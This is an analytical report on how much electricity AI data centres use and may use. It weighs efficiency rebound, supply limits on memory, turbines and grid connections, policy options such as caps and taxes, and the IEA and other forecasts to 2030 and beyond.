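A 2025 paper by Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford treats rebound as a central risk of AI. According to Raza and colleagues, they argue that efficiency can't guarantee a net reduction without governance and limits on demand. Raza and colleagues agree, but say that nobody can yet firmly establish cause and effect. They say the evidence can show that the conditions for a rebound exist: energy per query has fallen, use has risen quickly, and forecasts of electricity demand are growing.

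Adapting open models is one example of how efficiency gains can increase demand. Newer methods adjust a small set of added parameters instead of retraining the whole network, so almost anyone can afford to make a specialised version. One study counted 146 versions of a single model family. By one estimate, making all the versions of Meta's Llama 3 took between half and three times the 7.7 million GPU-hours that Meta spent training the original.

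The figures given don't add up to that. At 1 to 500 GPU-hours per version, 146 versions would take at most 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the original training. Reaching even half of the original training would take 7,700 versions at 500 GPU-hours each. There may be that many unrecorded versions, but for the documented ones this indirect rebound is small. Rebound in answering requests is likely to matter much more, since a single coding agent can use thousands of tokens a second.

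### The KAIST model

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to combine efficiency, price and economic growth in one model of AI's electricity use. Kim, Ahn and colleagues added AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model, which links the economy, energy, land use and emissions, and ran it for the United States up to 2050. In the model, AI competes with other users for electricity, so its growth can affect power prices.

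Electricity use is again the amount of computing multiplied by its energy intensity, but the amount of computing now depends on the price of AI services and on incomes instead of being set in advance. The central value for income elasticity, the percentage rise in demand when income rises by 1%, is 2.5. The central value for price elasticity is 0.7.

Kim and colleagues compare three paths for efficiency:

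| Path | Calculations per unit of energy | Gain per year | Electricity for AI in US data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Never improve | 0% | 420 TWh in 2030, 830 TWh in 2050 |
| Slow | Rise by about 180% a decade | about 11% | Somewhat below the baseline |
| Rapid | Double every 2.34 years until 2035 | about 34% | Implausibly low, in the researchers' own view |

The 830 TWh would be about 10% of American electricity use in 2050. The 2030 figure is high, since the IEA expects AI-focused data centres worldwide to use 465 TWh that year. The rapid path is the closest to AI chips' recent improvement of 30–40% a year.

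Combining the rebound formula with income growth shows when demand outruns efficiency in a model like this:

growth in electricity ≈ income elasticity × income growth − (1 − price elasticity × share) × efficiency growth

If incomes grow by 2% a year, electricity use rises on the slow path when the income elasticity is above a threshold between 1.6 and 5. On the rapid path, the threshold is between about 4.5 and 15. The lower figure in each range assumes that efficiency affects the whole cost of AI, and the higher one that it affects almost none of it. In the full model, too, demand growth outweighs efficiency gains at moderate income elasticities on the slow path, but only at very high ones on the rapid path. Once the rapid improvement ends in 2035, nothing offsets the growth in demand. How long efficiency keeps improving therefore matters as much as how fast, and it can shift by decades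 the date when demand growth starts to exceed efficiency gains.

Kim and colleagues also varied the elasticities one at a time. Raising the income elasticity to 3.5 increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%. Changing the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changed it by no more than 5% in either direction. They conclude that AI's electricity use responds weakly to price and strongly to income, and that price-based policies alone would have limited effect.

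The weak response to price largely follows from the study's assumptions. The researchers took their low range for price elasticity, 0.2 to 0.7, from studies of internet services and Bitcoin, not from data on AI. They also ran the sensitivity test on the baseline path, where energy per calculation never improves. The price of AI services hardly changes on that path, so even a high elasticity would have little effect on demand. The test therefore can't show how much extra use an efficiency gain would bring.

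The policy conclusion may still be right for a different reason. If electricity is 5% of the cost of AI, doubling the price of electricity makes AI about 5% more expensive. With a price elasticity of 0.7, that reduces use by about 3%.

The income elasticity is also based on other industries. The appendix derives a range of 1.6 to 2.0 from comparable services and describes values up to 2.5 as a more aggressive case, yet the main results use 2.5 as the central value. Even with this higher value, demand in the model grows slowly. The baseline holds energy per calculation constant, so computing grows only as fast as electricity use, doubling between 2030 and 2050. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. With incomes growing by 2% a year, that would require an income elasticity of about 55.

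## What limits the growth of data centres' electricity use?

For the next few years, data centres' electricity use depends mostly on how many servers companies can build, power and pay for, and much less on how much reasoning people want. Makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need, can supply enough for at most about 25 gigawatts (GW) of new AI servers a year through 2027. Each year's new servers would use roughly 175 TWh annually, two and a half times what data centres added in 2025. This limit is high, but it keeps growth from accelerating indefinitely. Hardly any governments limit data centres' electricity use, and many offer tax breaks to companies that build them.

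### Why servers set the pace

electricity per year = server capacity × average load × PUE × hours in a year

If demand for reasoning suddenly doubles, operators can't double their servers that month, so they can only run the existing ones harder. A busy AI server already draws about 70% of its maximum power, so running every server at maximum power would raise electricity use by at most 43%. Growth beyond that would need new servers, and the IEA likewise builds its projections from server shipments.

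Every new server needs memory, a transformer, a power supply and money, so the scarcest of these limits how fast data centres' electricity use can grow. A larger supply of memory would not raise electricity use if the finished servers then sat in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection.

### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh. Assume that AI servers average 70% of their maximum power, and that their buildings have a PUE of 1.15, the figure Smith and colleagues use for American AI facilities. A year's worth of servers at the memory ceiling then uses:

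25 GW × 0.70 × 1.15 × 8.76 = 176 TWh a year

That is about 7 TWh for each gigawatt shipped. The load is the weakest assumption. The total is 126 TWh at 50% load and 227 TWh at 90%.

If shipments stayed at 25 GW a year, electricity use would grow by the same amount each year, so the growth rate would fall. Adding 176 TWh a year to the initial 485 TWh would raise use by 36% in the first year, 27% in the second and 21% in the third, before subtracting the servers that companies retire. The 85% annual growth implied by recent chip sales can continue only if the gigawatts shipped also grow by 85% a year.

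The real increase will probably be smaller than this conversion suggests. The IEA's central projection has companies adding about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. At 7 TWh a year per GW, one year's additions would use 141 TWh annually. Yet the IEA expects the annual electricity use of AI-focused data centres to rise by only about 310 TWh between 2025 and 2030. Adding even 15 GW a year would bring 75 GW of new servers by 2030, which would use about 530 TWh a year. Some new servers will replace old ones, and some will go to ordinary data centres. The average load may also be well below 70%, though it would have to be about 41% to explain the whole gap by itself.

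### Memory and packaging

In 2025 the main bottleneck in the chip supply chain was advanced packaging, the last stage of production, which encloses the silicon and connects it to power and cooling. Late that year, memory became the main bottleneck. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027, according to the IEA. High-bandwidth memory also takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks.

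A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the IEA expected the memory shortage to last until at least late 2027. More recently, SK Hynix, the South Korean company that supplies Nvidia, forecast that it would last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). In July, its chief executive had said that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). SK Hynix benefits when people believe memory will stay scarce, but customers have acted on that belief by signing contracts for more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

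Buyers' plans for 2028 look even larger. The brokerage Meritz Securities found that Broadcom, Nvidia, Google and AMD together wanted 95–100 billion gigabits of high-bandwidth memory for that year (박, 2026, *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?*). That is 1.7–1.8 times market researchers' forecast for all buyers. The total may overstate real demand. Broadcom helps design Google's AI chips, so the two companies may be counting some of the same memory, and buyers tend to ask for more than they need when they expect a shortage.

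Chipmakers could instead build too much capacity. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that investors are reconsidering whether record spending on AI data centres could eventually push the memory market back into oversupply, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also warns of possible overcapacity. Even a shortage that lasts until 2030 would not hold electricity use at its present level, because supply can grow every year and still fall short of demand. SK Hynix, for example, is raising its investment in capacity from about 30 trillion won in 2025 to at least 40 trillion (about $30 billion) in 2026.

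Electricity use also grows more slowly if designers give servers more memory per watt of computing, as they have been doing to serve agents. The same memory output then goes into fewer gigawatts of servers, though each server can handle more agent work.

Helium supply is a newer worry. Chip factories use helium for cooling and have no good substitute, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Manufacturers have so far relied on stocks and other suppliers.

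### Transformers, turbines and grid connections

Power equipment takes longer to get than chips. Transformers, which convert grid electricity to the voltage a site uses, take an average of two to three years to arrive, according to the IEA. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production by 50% by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

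Utilities want gas turbines for new power stations, and some data centres want them for their own sites, but delivery can take about five years. In August 2026, Siemens Energy was quoting three years or more. GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, and its backlog had reached 116 GW (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). It had reported 83 GW of backlog and reservations at the end of 2025, up from 62 GW three months before.

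The queue for gas turbines is unlikely to shorten soon. Manufacturers are expanding, and the Italian company Ansaldo Energia is returning to the U.S. market to compete with them (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). But Siemens Energy's executives think high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). They also pointed to orders from many other industries, so a slump in AI would not free all the capacity.

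Grid connections take longest, up to five to ten years in many places, because engineers have to study every application, including those for projects that will never be built. In Texas, large users of electricity, about three quarters of them data centres, had asked the state's grid operator for 63 GW of connections by December 2024. By January 2026 the requests exceeded 230 GW, compared with the state's record demand of 85 GW. The IEA expects companies to build only a limited and uncertain share of these projects.

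Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power from gas. An AI data centre's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and the site needs spare generators in case one fails, so the IEA calculates that it needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore need 130–170 megawatts of turbines, which come from the same makers with the same backlogs. The agency expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030, mostly in the United States, where about a fifth of the planned projects had begun clearing land or building. The first small nuclear reactors are not due until around 2030.

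Waits for grid connections have not stopped growth so far. The capacity of the largest AI sites more than tripled in 18 months. This may be partly because operators often request a larger connection than they need at first and fill it gradually, so they can add servers for some time without applying again.

### Money

The leading cloud companies and their newer rivals plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025, and most of it will go on data centres. An advanced AI data centre, including its servers, costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power station. At that price, $715 billion would pay for 14–18 GW. There is enough memory available for 25 GW, which would cost $1.0–1.25 trillion. Other companies and governments are also building data centres, but on these figures money may limit growth before memory does.

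Until recently these companies paid for data centres out of their own earnings. In 2025 they issued about $200 billion of debt, and in 2026 the spending will absorb almost all the cash they generate. The IEA estimates that the growth it projects will cost $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, so lenders and shareholders will have to supply much of the money.

Investors can change their minds much faster than factories can expand. The market value of the specialist AI cloud companies more than doubled between March and October 2025, but they had lost almost all of that gain by February 2026. In October 2026 SK Hynix's shares were just over 50% below their peak that year, despite record profits. Ganglani attributes the fall in AI shares to worries about returns and to delays in building data centres, so a shortage of power that delays construction can also reduce funding.

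Demand for reasoning affects electricity use mainly through this financing, with a delay of a year or more while companies build. If customers stop paying well for reasoning models and agents, construction will slow, but the servers already running will probably stay on, because electricity is a small part of their cost.

### Local opposition

In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth an estimated $98 billion. If that sum includes the servers, it represents 2–2.5 GW of capacity, a large amount for a single quarter. Some projects will go ahead later or elsewhere. The IEA says residents are increasingly concerned about electricity prices and the environment, and that these concerns could also lead to the industry losing its tax breaks.

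| Limit | How tight it is | When it may ease |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Enough for about 25 GW of AI servers a year | Late 2027 at the earliest (IEA); after 2030 (SK Hynix) |
| Advanced packaging | Limited output in 2025 | Less pressing than memory since late 2025 |
| Transformers | Two to three years' wait | Gradually, as factories expand to 2030 |
| Gas turbines | Three to five years' wait | Possibly not before 2035 |
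| Grid connections | Up to five to ten years' wait | Slowly, and differently in each region |
| Capital | $715 billion planned for 2026 | Could ease or tighten within months |
| Local opposition | 20 US projects blocked or delayed in one quarter | No sign of easing |

### Caps and taxes

These limits are all accidental, and the IEA expects the physical ones to start relaxing after 2030. Wiesner and colleagues want governments to set deliberate limits. They propose a cap on the total energy available to data centres for training and inference, or "compute budgets" for people and institutions. They also suggest software that would let a model train or test itself only within a verified limit on resources. They argue that a cap works by definition, because total use can't exceed it however much efficiency improves.

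A fixed cap on energy use would slow the growth of computing without stopping it. If chips' energy efficiency improved by 35% a year, computing could still double about every 2.3 years, compared with its recent growth of 2.5 times a year. Under a fixed cap on compute, electricity use would fall by about 26% a year as new chips replaced old ones. The energy cap would also preserve the incentive to make models and chips more efficient, since that would be the only way to do more with the same energy.

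A cap in one country guarantees less than Wiesner and colleagues' argument implies, because data centres can move. Singapore paused new projects in 2019 and has since reversed the policy, inviting applications for 200 megawatts, or about 1.4 TWh a year on the assumptions above. Meanwhile, companies have proposed more than 6 GW across Southeast Asia, with neighbouring Malaysia a main driver. Malaysia also offers its own incentives, so Singapore's pause probably doesn't explain all of these proposals. A worldwide cap would need the agreement of governments that are competing to attract data centres.

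Their second proposal is a Pigouvian tax, which charges companies for the environmental damage they cause. The tax would have to be very high to change how much AI people use, because electricity is only about 5% of the cost. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and a government wants to cut AI use by a fifth. With the price elasticity of 0.7 that Kim and colleagues assume, the price of AI would have to rise by 38%, which would require a tax of about 75 cents a kilowatt-hour. With an elasticity of 1.1, the tax would have to be about 45 cents. A carbon tax of $100 a tonne would add about 4 cents a kilowatt-hour to the cost of electricity from a gas plant that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and would cut AI use by only 1–2%. The carbon tax would do more to change where the electricity comes from.

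Wiesner and colleagues also suggest reserving the most compute-intensive reasoning for uses with clear social value, such as cancer research or climate modelling, and restricting it for holiday planning, advertising and entertainment. That would be hard to enforce, because the same model serves all of these uses and somebody would have to inspect the requests. It might also save little electricity. Ten billion long reasoning answers a day would use only about 3% of data centres' electricity, and the restriction would not reduce what training, coding agents and business systems use.

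### What governments have done

Most policy encourages data centres to expand. At least 37 American states give them tax incentives, India added new ones in its 2026 budget, and the European Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. China also supports construction, although its leaders have warned against overinvestment and many projects there have fallen through.

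American regulators are mainly trying to connect data centres faster. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six large grid operators to speed up connections, according to PYMNTS's *FERC Orders Grid Operators to Fast-Track Data Center Connections* (2026). Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the order fell short of what the Trump administration wanted.

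PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, came closer to setting a limit when it planned to cut power to large new users that didn't bring matching new generation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed instead to study new users and new power stations together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would shorten the paperwork, but not the wait for turbines or power lines.

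Governments have gone further with disclosure rules than with caps. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. Reporting doesn't reduce consumption by itself, but a government can't enforce a cap or set a sensible tax without it, as Wiesner and colleagues acknowledge.

The IEA favours flexible connections over limits on yearly use. A data centre gets its connection sooner if it agrees to draw less from the grid when supplies are tight. If it gave up 100 hours a year, it would lose only about 1% of its electricity. Such agreements reduce the load on the grid at peak times, but they probably raise total electricity use, because more data centres can connect to the same grid.

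## What do the forecasts say about 2030 and after?

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, almost twice as much as in 2025 and about 3% of the world's total. Its scenarios for 2035 range from about 700 TWh to more than 1,700 TWh. Reasoning models have little direct effect on these figures because the agency starts from the number of servers that manufacturers are likely to ship, regardless of what those servers compute.

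Forecasters mainly use three methods to project computing's electricity use. They count servers, add up the data centres that developers have announced or asked a utility to connect, or estimate how many tasks people will give AI and how much electricity each will take. Only the task-based method includes reasoning explicitly, but it is the least reliable of the three.

### Counting servers

The IEA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory both estimate the number of servers in use by subtracting retired servers from those shipped. They then calculate electricity use from the average load and the PUE. The research firm Omdia gives the IEA shipment figures for past years and projections for the next five. Accelerators matter most because they draw so much power.

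Electricity use depends on how many servers are running, not how many ship in a year. The IEA expects manufacturers to ship 2.2 times as many accelerators in 2030 as in 2025, but it expects electricity use in AI-focused data centres to triple, because each year's machines are added to those already running.

The strength of this method is that a server can't use electricity until somebody has made it, and factories plan years ahead. But shipments don't determine how long owners keep the servers or how hard they run them. If manufacturers ship 20 GW of AI servers every year and owners keep them for five years, 100 GW will eventually be running. If owners keep them for seven years, the total will be 140 GW, and electricity use will be 40% higher with no change in shipments.

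Average load matters about as much. With a PUE of 1.15, 75 GW of AI servers would use about 380 TWh a year at half load and 530 TWh at 70%. Agents that work through the night could raise electricity use by well over 100 TWh a year even if server shipments match Omdia's forecast.

The 2025 starting point is also partly an estimate. The IEA put it at 485 TWh before any of the four largest cloud companies had reported its use for that year. Together they reported using 110 TWh in 2024, up 20% on 2023. The industry's projections stop after five years, so the IEA has to make its own assumptions about chip production in the 2030s.

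### Counting projects

Utilities need to know where new demand will appear, since they have to build lines and power stations to meet it. They look at requests for grid connections because they can't work out the location from shipment figures.

The queue in Texas more than doubled in the four months to April 2025 and, by the IEA's count, passed 230 GW by January 2026. If data centres made up three quarters of it, as in late 2024, and all of them were built and drew 70% of their requested power on average, they would use about 1,060 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030.

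Part of the excess comes from duplicates. A developer who wants the fastest connection can ask several utilities about what will end up as one data centre. Other projects never find a customer or a lender, and those that do go ahead often ask for more power than they need at first. An estimate has to correct for all of this:

electricity = requested power × share left after removing duplicates × share built × average use of the connection × hours in a year

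Suppose developers request 100 GW of grid connections, each real project appears in three queues, half of the real projects are built, and those draw 60% of their connection capacity on average. Average demand would then be 10 GW, or 88 TWh a year, instead of 100 GW, or 876 TWh. These three corrections are hypothetical, and nobody knows the true values.

Many regulators are now asking for larger upfront payments and setting tighter deadlines, and some connect whichever project is ready first. These rules should make connection queues a better guide to future demand. Queues can also understate future demand, because a data centre that generates all its own power from gas may never apply for a connection.

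Outside the largest markets, a single project can change the outlook. In the Middle East, the planned gigawatt-scale sites are about ten times as large as all the region's existing data centres. If all the commercial projects planned worldwide at the start of 2026 went ahead, global data-centre capacity would at least double, but the IEA doesn't treat those plans as a forecast.

Satellite images can help separate real projects from those that exist only on paper. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 GW. At an average load of 70%, they would use about 307 TWh a year, close to the 310 TWh increase that the IEA expects for all AI-focused data centres between 2025 and 2030. The comparison is rough, since some of that capacity is already running and some may arrive after 2030. Satellite images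 also can't show how many of a building's racks are full.

### Counting tasks

The remaining method extends the estimates of today's AI use into the future, by projecting the number of tasks, the tokens per task and the energy per token. Reasoning and agents appear here directly, as more tokens per task. The trouble is that all of these are changing several-fold a year, in different directions. Language models, including agents, use somewhere between 10 and 90 TWh a year at present. Take 40 TWh for 2026, and suppose that the number of tokens keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, as traffic through Google's API recently did. The result for 2030 then depends on how fast the energy per token falls:

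| Energy per token each year | Growth in electricity per year | Electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a quarter | 1.15 times | 70 TWh |
| Falls to a third | 1.53 times | 220 TWh |
| Falls to a half | 2.3 times | 1,120 TWh |

All three rates are plausible given recent evidence. Starting from 10 or 90 TWh instead of 40 would widen the range to 17–2,500 TWh. The assumption about tokens is just as uncertain, since four more years of 4.6-fold annual growth would multiply the number of tokens by about 450.

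Counting tasks is more useful as a check on the shipment forecasts, because it shows how much work the servers would need. Suppose AI-focused data centres spent all of the 465 TWh that the IEA expects them to use in 2030 on a single kind of task, at today's energy per task. With 8.5 billion people in the world, that would allow each person about:

- 500 ordinary chat answers a day, at 0.3 Wh
- 37 long reasoning answers a day, at 4 Wh
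- three agent tasks a day, at 50 Wh

Nobody needs 500 chatbot answers a day, and it would take even more to use the forecast electricity if energy per answer kept falling. Training and other uses will take a large share of the electricity, but the forecast still depends on people and companies adopting kinds of AI that use much more energy. The IEA said in its June 2026 slides that AI's projected energy growth "rests on the rise of new modes".

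The agency calculates electricity use from servers, but it relies on reasoning, agents and video to explain why companies would buy so many. If those uses disappoint, customers will cancel orders and the shipment projections will be too high.

### The IEA's cases

The IEA has used the same four cases since its 2025 report on energy and AI. The Base Case is its central projection, and the other three vary the assumptions about AI adoption, efficiency or equipment supply. In 2026 it added an "exploration" of higher growth after 2030. The 2035 figures below come from *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the 2025 report.

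| Case | Main assumptions | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Strong growth in AI, held back by shortages of equipment and grid connections | 950 TWh | about 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption; factories expand and waits for grid connections shorten | about 1,250 TWh in the 2025 report; closer to Base in 2026 | over 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as in Base; better-sized and more efficient models, and more computing on users' own devices | below Base | about 970 TWh |
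| Headwinds | Slower adoption and weak revenue; local opposition, power shortages, high interest rates or trade barriers | below Base | about 700 TWh |
| Exploration (2026) | Shortages ease and energy-intensive uses of AI spread quickly | begins after 2030 | possibly above Lift-Off |

High Efficiency is the only case that changes efficiency but not demand, and it cuts electricity use in 2035 by about a fifth. It assumes that nobody uses the savings to run more AI, which is favourable given how strongly users have responded to cheaper tokens. Headwinds is the only case in which anything like the old stability returns, with electricity use levelling off at around 700 TWh because demand is weak and projects are blocked.

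The Lift-Off total for 2035 is about 45% above the Base Case and would be around 4.4% of the world's electricity, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. The Base Case share for 2030 can be checked against the IEA's totals for all uses, which Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives as 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030. On those totals, data centres' share would rise from 1.7% to 2.8%, and they would account for 465 of the 5,400 TWh of growth, or about 9%.

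The growth rates behind the Base Case are more revealing than its totals:

| | Growth in 2025 | Average growth per year, 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 17% | 14% |
| AI-focused data centres | 50% | 25% |
| Other data centres | 6% | 8% |

The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to grow half as fast over the next five years as it did in 2025, while growth elsewhere speeds up a little. The predicted slowdown in AI-focused data centres will be easy to test. If their use grows by 50% again in both 2026 and 2027, it will reach about 350 TWh in 2027, and growth would then have to drop at once to 10% a year to match the forecast of 465 TWh in 2030. The 75% rise in the big cloud companies' spending plans for 2026 makes an immediate slowdown look unlikely, though shortages of memory and grid connections could still cause one.

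After 2030, growth in the Base Case slows again, to about 5% a year. Data centres' electricity use grew at nearly the same rate between 2005 and 2010, before it became stable. If their use instead kept growing at 14% a year after 2030, it would reach about 1,860 TWh in 2035, above the Lift-Off figure. The IEA considers growth faster than the Base Case a real possibility, because investment in chip and equipment factories could relieve today's shortages just as energy-hungry uses of AI become common.

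The cases count only the electricity that data centres use themselves. The IEA estimates that if AI also makes economies grow faster, the world's total energy demand in 2035 could be 1–4% higher than otherwise. However, known uses of AI to run factories, buildings and power systems better could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) by 2035, three times what data centres would use that year in the Base Case. Much of that saving would be fuel, not electricity, and it depends on companies overcoming a lack of digital skills, data and equipment.

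### Why the Base Case rose by only 5 TWh

In April 2025, the IEA's Base Case projected that data centres would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030. A year later, it projected 950 TWh. In between, reasoning models became standard, agents became common, and the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment. The 5 TWh increase is about two days of data centres' projected use in 2030.

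The IEA explains that two revisions to its forecast cancelled out. Investment and the list of planned projects grew much faster than it had expected, which pushed the forecast up, but memory, turbines and grid connections became scarcer, which pushed it down. Electricity use in 2025 had also grown in line with its projection, so the new forecast began from the same starting point.

The forecasting method is also part of the reason the figure for 2030 has barely changed. Extra demand for reasoning raises a shipment forecast only after it has led chipmakers to plan more factories. The small change is therefore weak evidence that reasoning needs little electricity.

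The range around the central figure changed more, narrowing up to 2030 and widening afterwards. The IEA now puts its Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case up to 2030, because factories and grids can't expand fast enough for a boom on the scale it considered possible in 2025. The Headwinds and High Efficiency cases now fall away from the Base Case later than before, because money has already been committed and there is a clear move towards agents and other energy-intensive kinds of AI.

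### The latest outlook

The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, forecasts that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Euronews and Kitson (2026), *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. This could be a small upward revision of April's forecast of 950 TWh, or the same forecast rounded. If it is a revision, average growth between 2025 and 2030 rises from 14% to about 16% a year.

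The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the outlook's Stated Policies Scenario, which is separate from the four cases for data centres. The outlook's scenarios differ in what governments do, while the cases differ in how AI and its supply chains develop. In *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) writes that Stated Policies covers measures that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, and leaves out pledges without firm policy behind them. Evans adds that the main scenarios changed little over the year, despite the energy crisis caused by the conflict around the Strait of Hormuz.

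金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese financial news article, reports that about three quarters of the expected growth will go to data centres for training and running AI. In April's Base Case, AI-focused sites accounted for two thirds of the growth in electricity use. If the new share also refers to electricity rather than investment, AI-focused data centres would use about 540 TWh in 2030 instead of 465.

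Kitson's headline figure is a 70% rise in data centres' carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. If electricity use doubles over the same period, generating each kilowatt-hour would have to emit about 15% less carbon dioxide than now.

### Forecasts for the United States

According to Berkeley Lab's latest model, American data centres used about 234 TWh in 2025, close to half of the world total. The laboratory's 2024 report projected that they would use 325–580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7–12% of the country's electricity. The range depends mostly on how many GPUs manufacturers ship and how companies run them. Use would have to grow 12% a year from 2025 to reach the bottom of the range and 35% a year to reach the top. If it kept growing at 22% a year, the rate modelled for 2025, it would be about 425 TWh in 2028, a little below the middle.

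The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation funded by American utilities, forecasts that data centres will use 9–17% of the country's electricity in 2030, up from 4.6–9.1% in its 2024 forecast. If everything else in the country went on using about 3,900 TWh a year, data centres would use roughly 390–800 TWh.

The lower end of EPRI's range is compatible with the IEA's 2025 report, which projected that American data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030, about 240 TWh more than in 2024. The upper end, 800 TWh, conflicts with the IEA's Base Case. Data centres outside the United States used about 250 TWh in 2025, so even if their use didn't grow at all, the world total would be 1,050 TWh, more than the Base Case projects. If American use kept growing by 22% a year, it would reach about 630 TWh in 2030, which would also leave very little room in the Base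 Case for growth elsewhere.

Data centres' electricity use in the United States still appears to be growing fast. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that the country's total electricity use will rise by close to 2% in 2026, or about 80 TWh, led by data centres, air conditioning and industry. Another 22% rise in data centres' use would account for about 50 TWh of that.

These forecasts treat reasoning models very differently:

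| Forecast | Result | How reasoning enters |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, Base Case | World: 950 TWh in 2030 | Through accelerator shipments; agents also delay the point where the lower cases diverge |
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | United States: 325–580 TWh in 2028 | Through GPU shipments and how busy the servers are |
| Texas connection requests | Over 230 GW requested by January 2026 | Not at all |
| Kim and colleagues, baseline | AI in US data centres: 420 TWh in 2030 | Not at all; incomes and prices determine demand |
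| Tasks and tokens, example above | Language models worldwide: 70–1,120 TWh in 2030 | Explicitly, as tokens per task |

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of data centres' electricity use have missed in both directions:

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Environmental Protection Agency, 2007 | US use would double if past trends continued | Up 24% from 2005 to 2010 | Too high |
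| Andrae and Edler, 2015, worst case | World: 1,200 TWh in 2020 | About 220–260 TWh | About five times too high |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | United States: 73 TWh in 2020 | 76 TWh by 2018 | Too low |
| Masanet and colleagues, 2020, if trends continued | World: about 210 TWh in 2023 | 300–380 TWh | Too low |
| IEA, 2025 | Growth in 2025 | 17%, in line with the projection | About right |

The forecasts that were too high underestimated how much efficiency would improve while demand for computing and data traffic grew fast. The 2020 *Science* study by Masanet and colleagues rebutted similar claims that data centres' electricity use had doubled in a decade. The forecasts that were too low were made at the end of the stable period and assumed its slow growth would continue.

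Masanet and colleagues deserve some credit for presenting their 210 TWh figure only as what would follow if trends continued, and for warning that the trends might not last.

The IEA's forecasting record is more mixed than one good year suggests. In January 2024, it wrote in *Electricity 2024* that data centres and cryptocurrency mining together could use 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central figure of just over 800 TWh. If data centres' electricity use grows by 17% again in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh. Adding the roughly 110 TWh that mining used in 2022 would bring the total to about 680 TWh, within the range but well below the central figure.

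Today's alarms about connection queues resemble the mistaken ones of the 2010s. Analysts back then assumed that each unit of data traffic would keep using the same amount of electricity, and people who add up connection requests today are similarly assuming that every request will lead to a building. An important difference is that measured electricity use was nearly flat during the earlier alarms and is now growing by 17% a year.

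At least one forecast from the AI boom has also proved too low. By 2025 Google's electricity use had passed the highest growth path that De Vries-Gao modelled in 2023.

Data centres' electricity use grew about as much in 2025 as the IEA had projected, even though major AI providers reported five times the revenue over a year. The number of servers that companies could make, connect and pay for limited the growth in electricity use. Higher revenue eventually lets companies buy more servers, and chipmakers are already building factories in response. If forecasters underestimated demand for AI in 2025 or 2026, the extra demand would therefore raise electricity use mostly from about 2028, when the new factories are producing. It would raise the IEA's forecasts once Omdia's projections include the extra chips.
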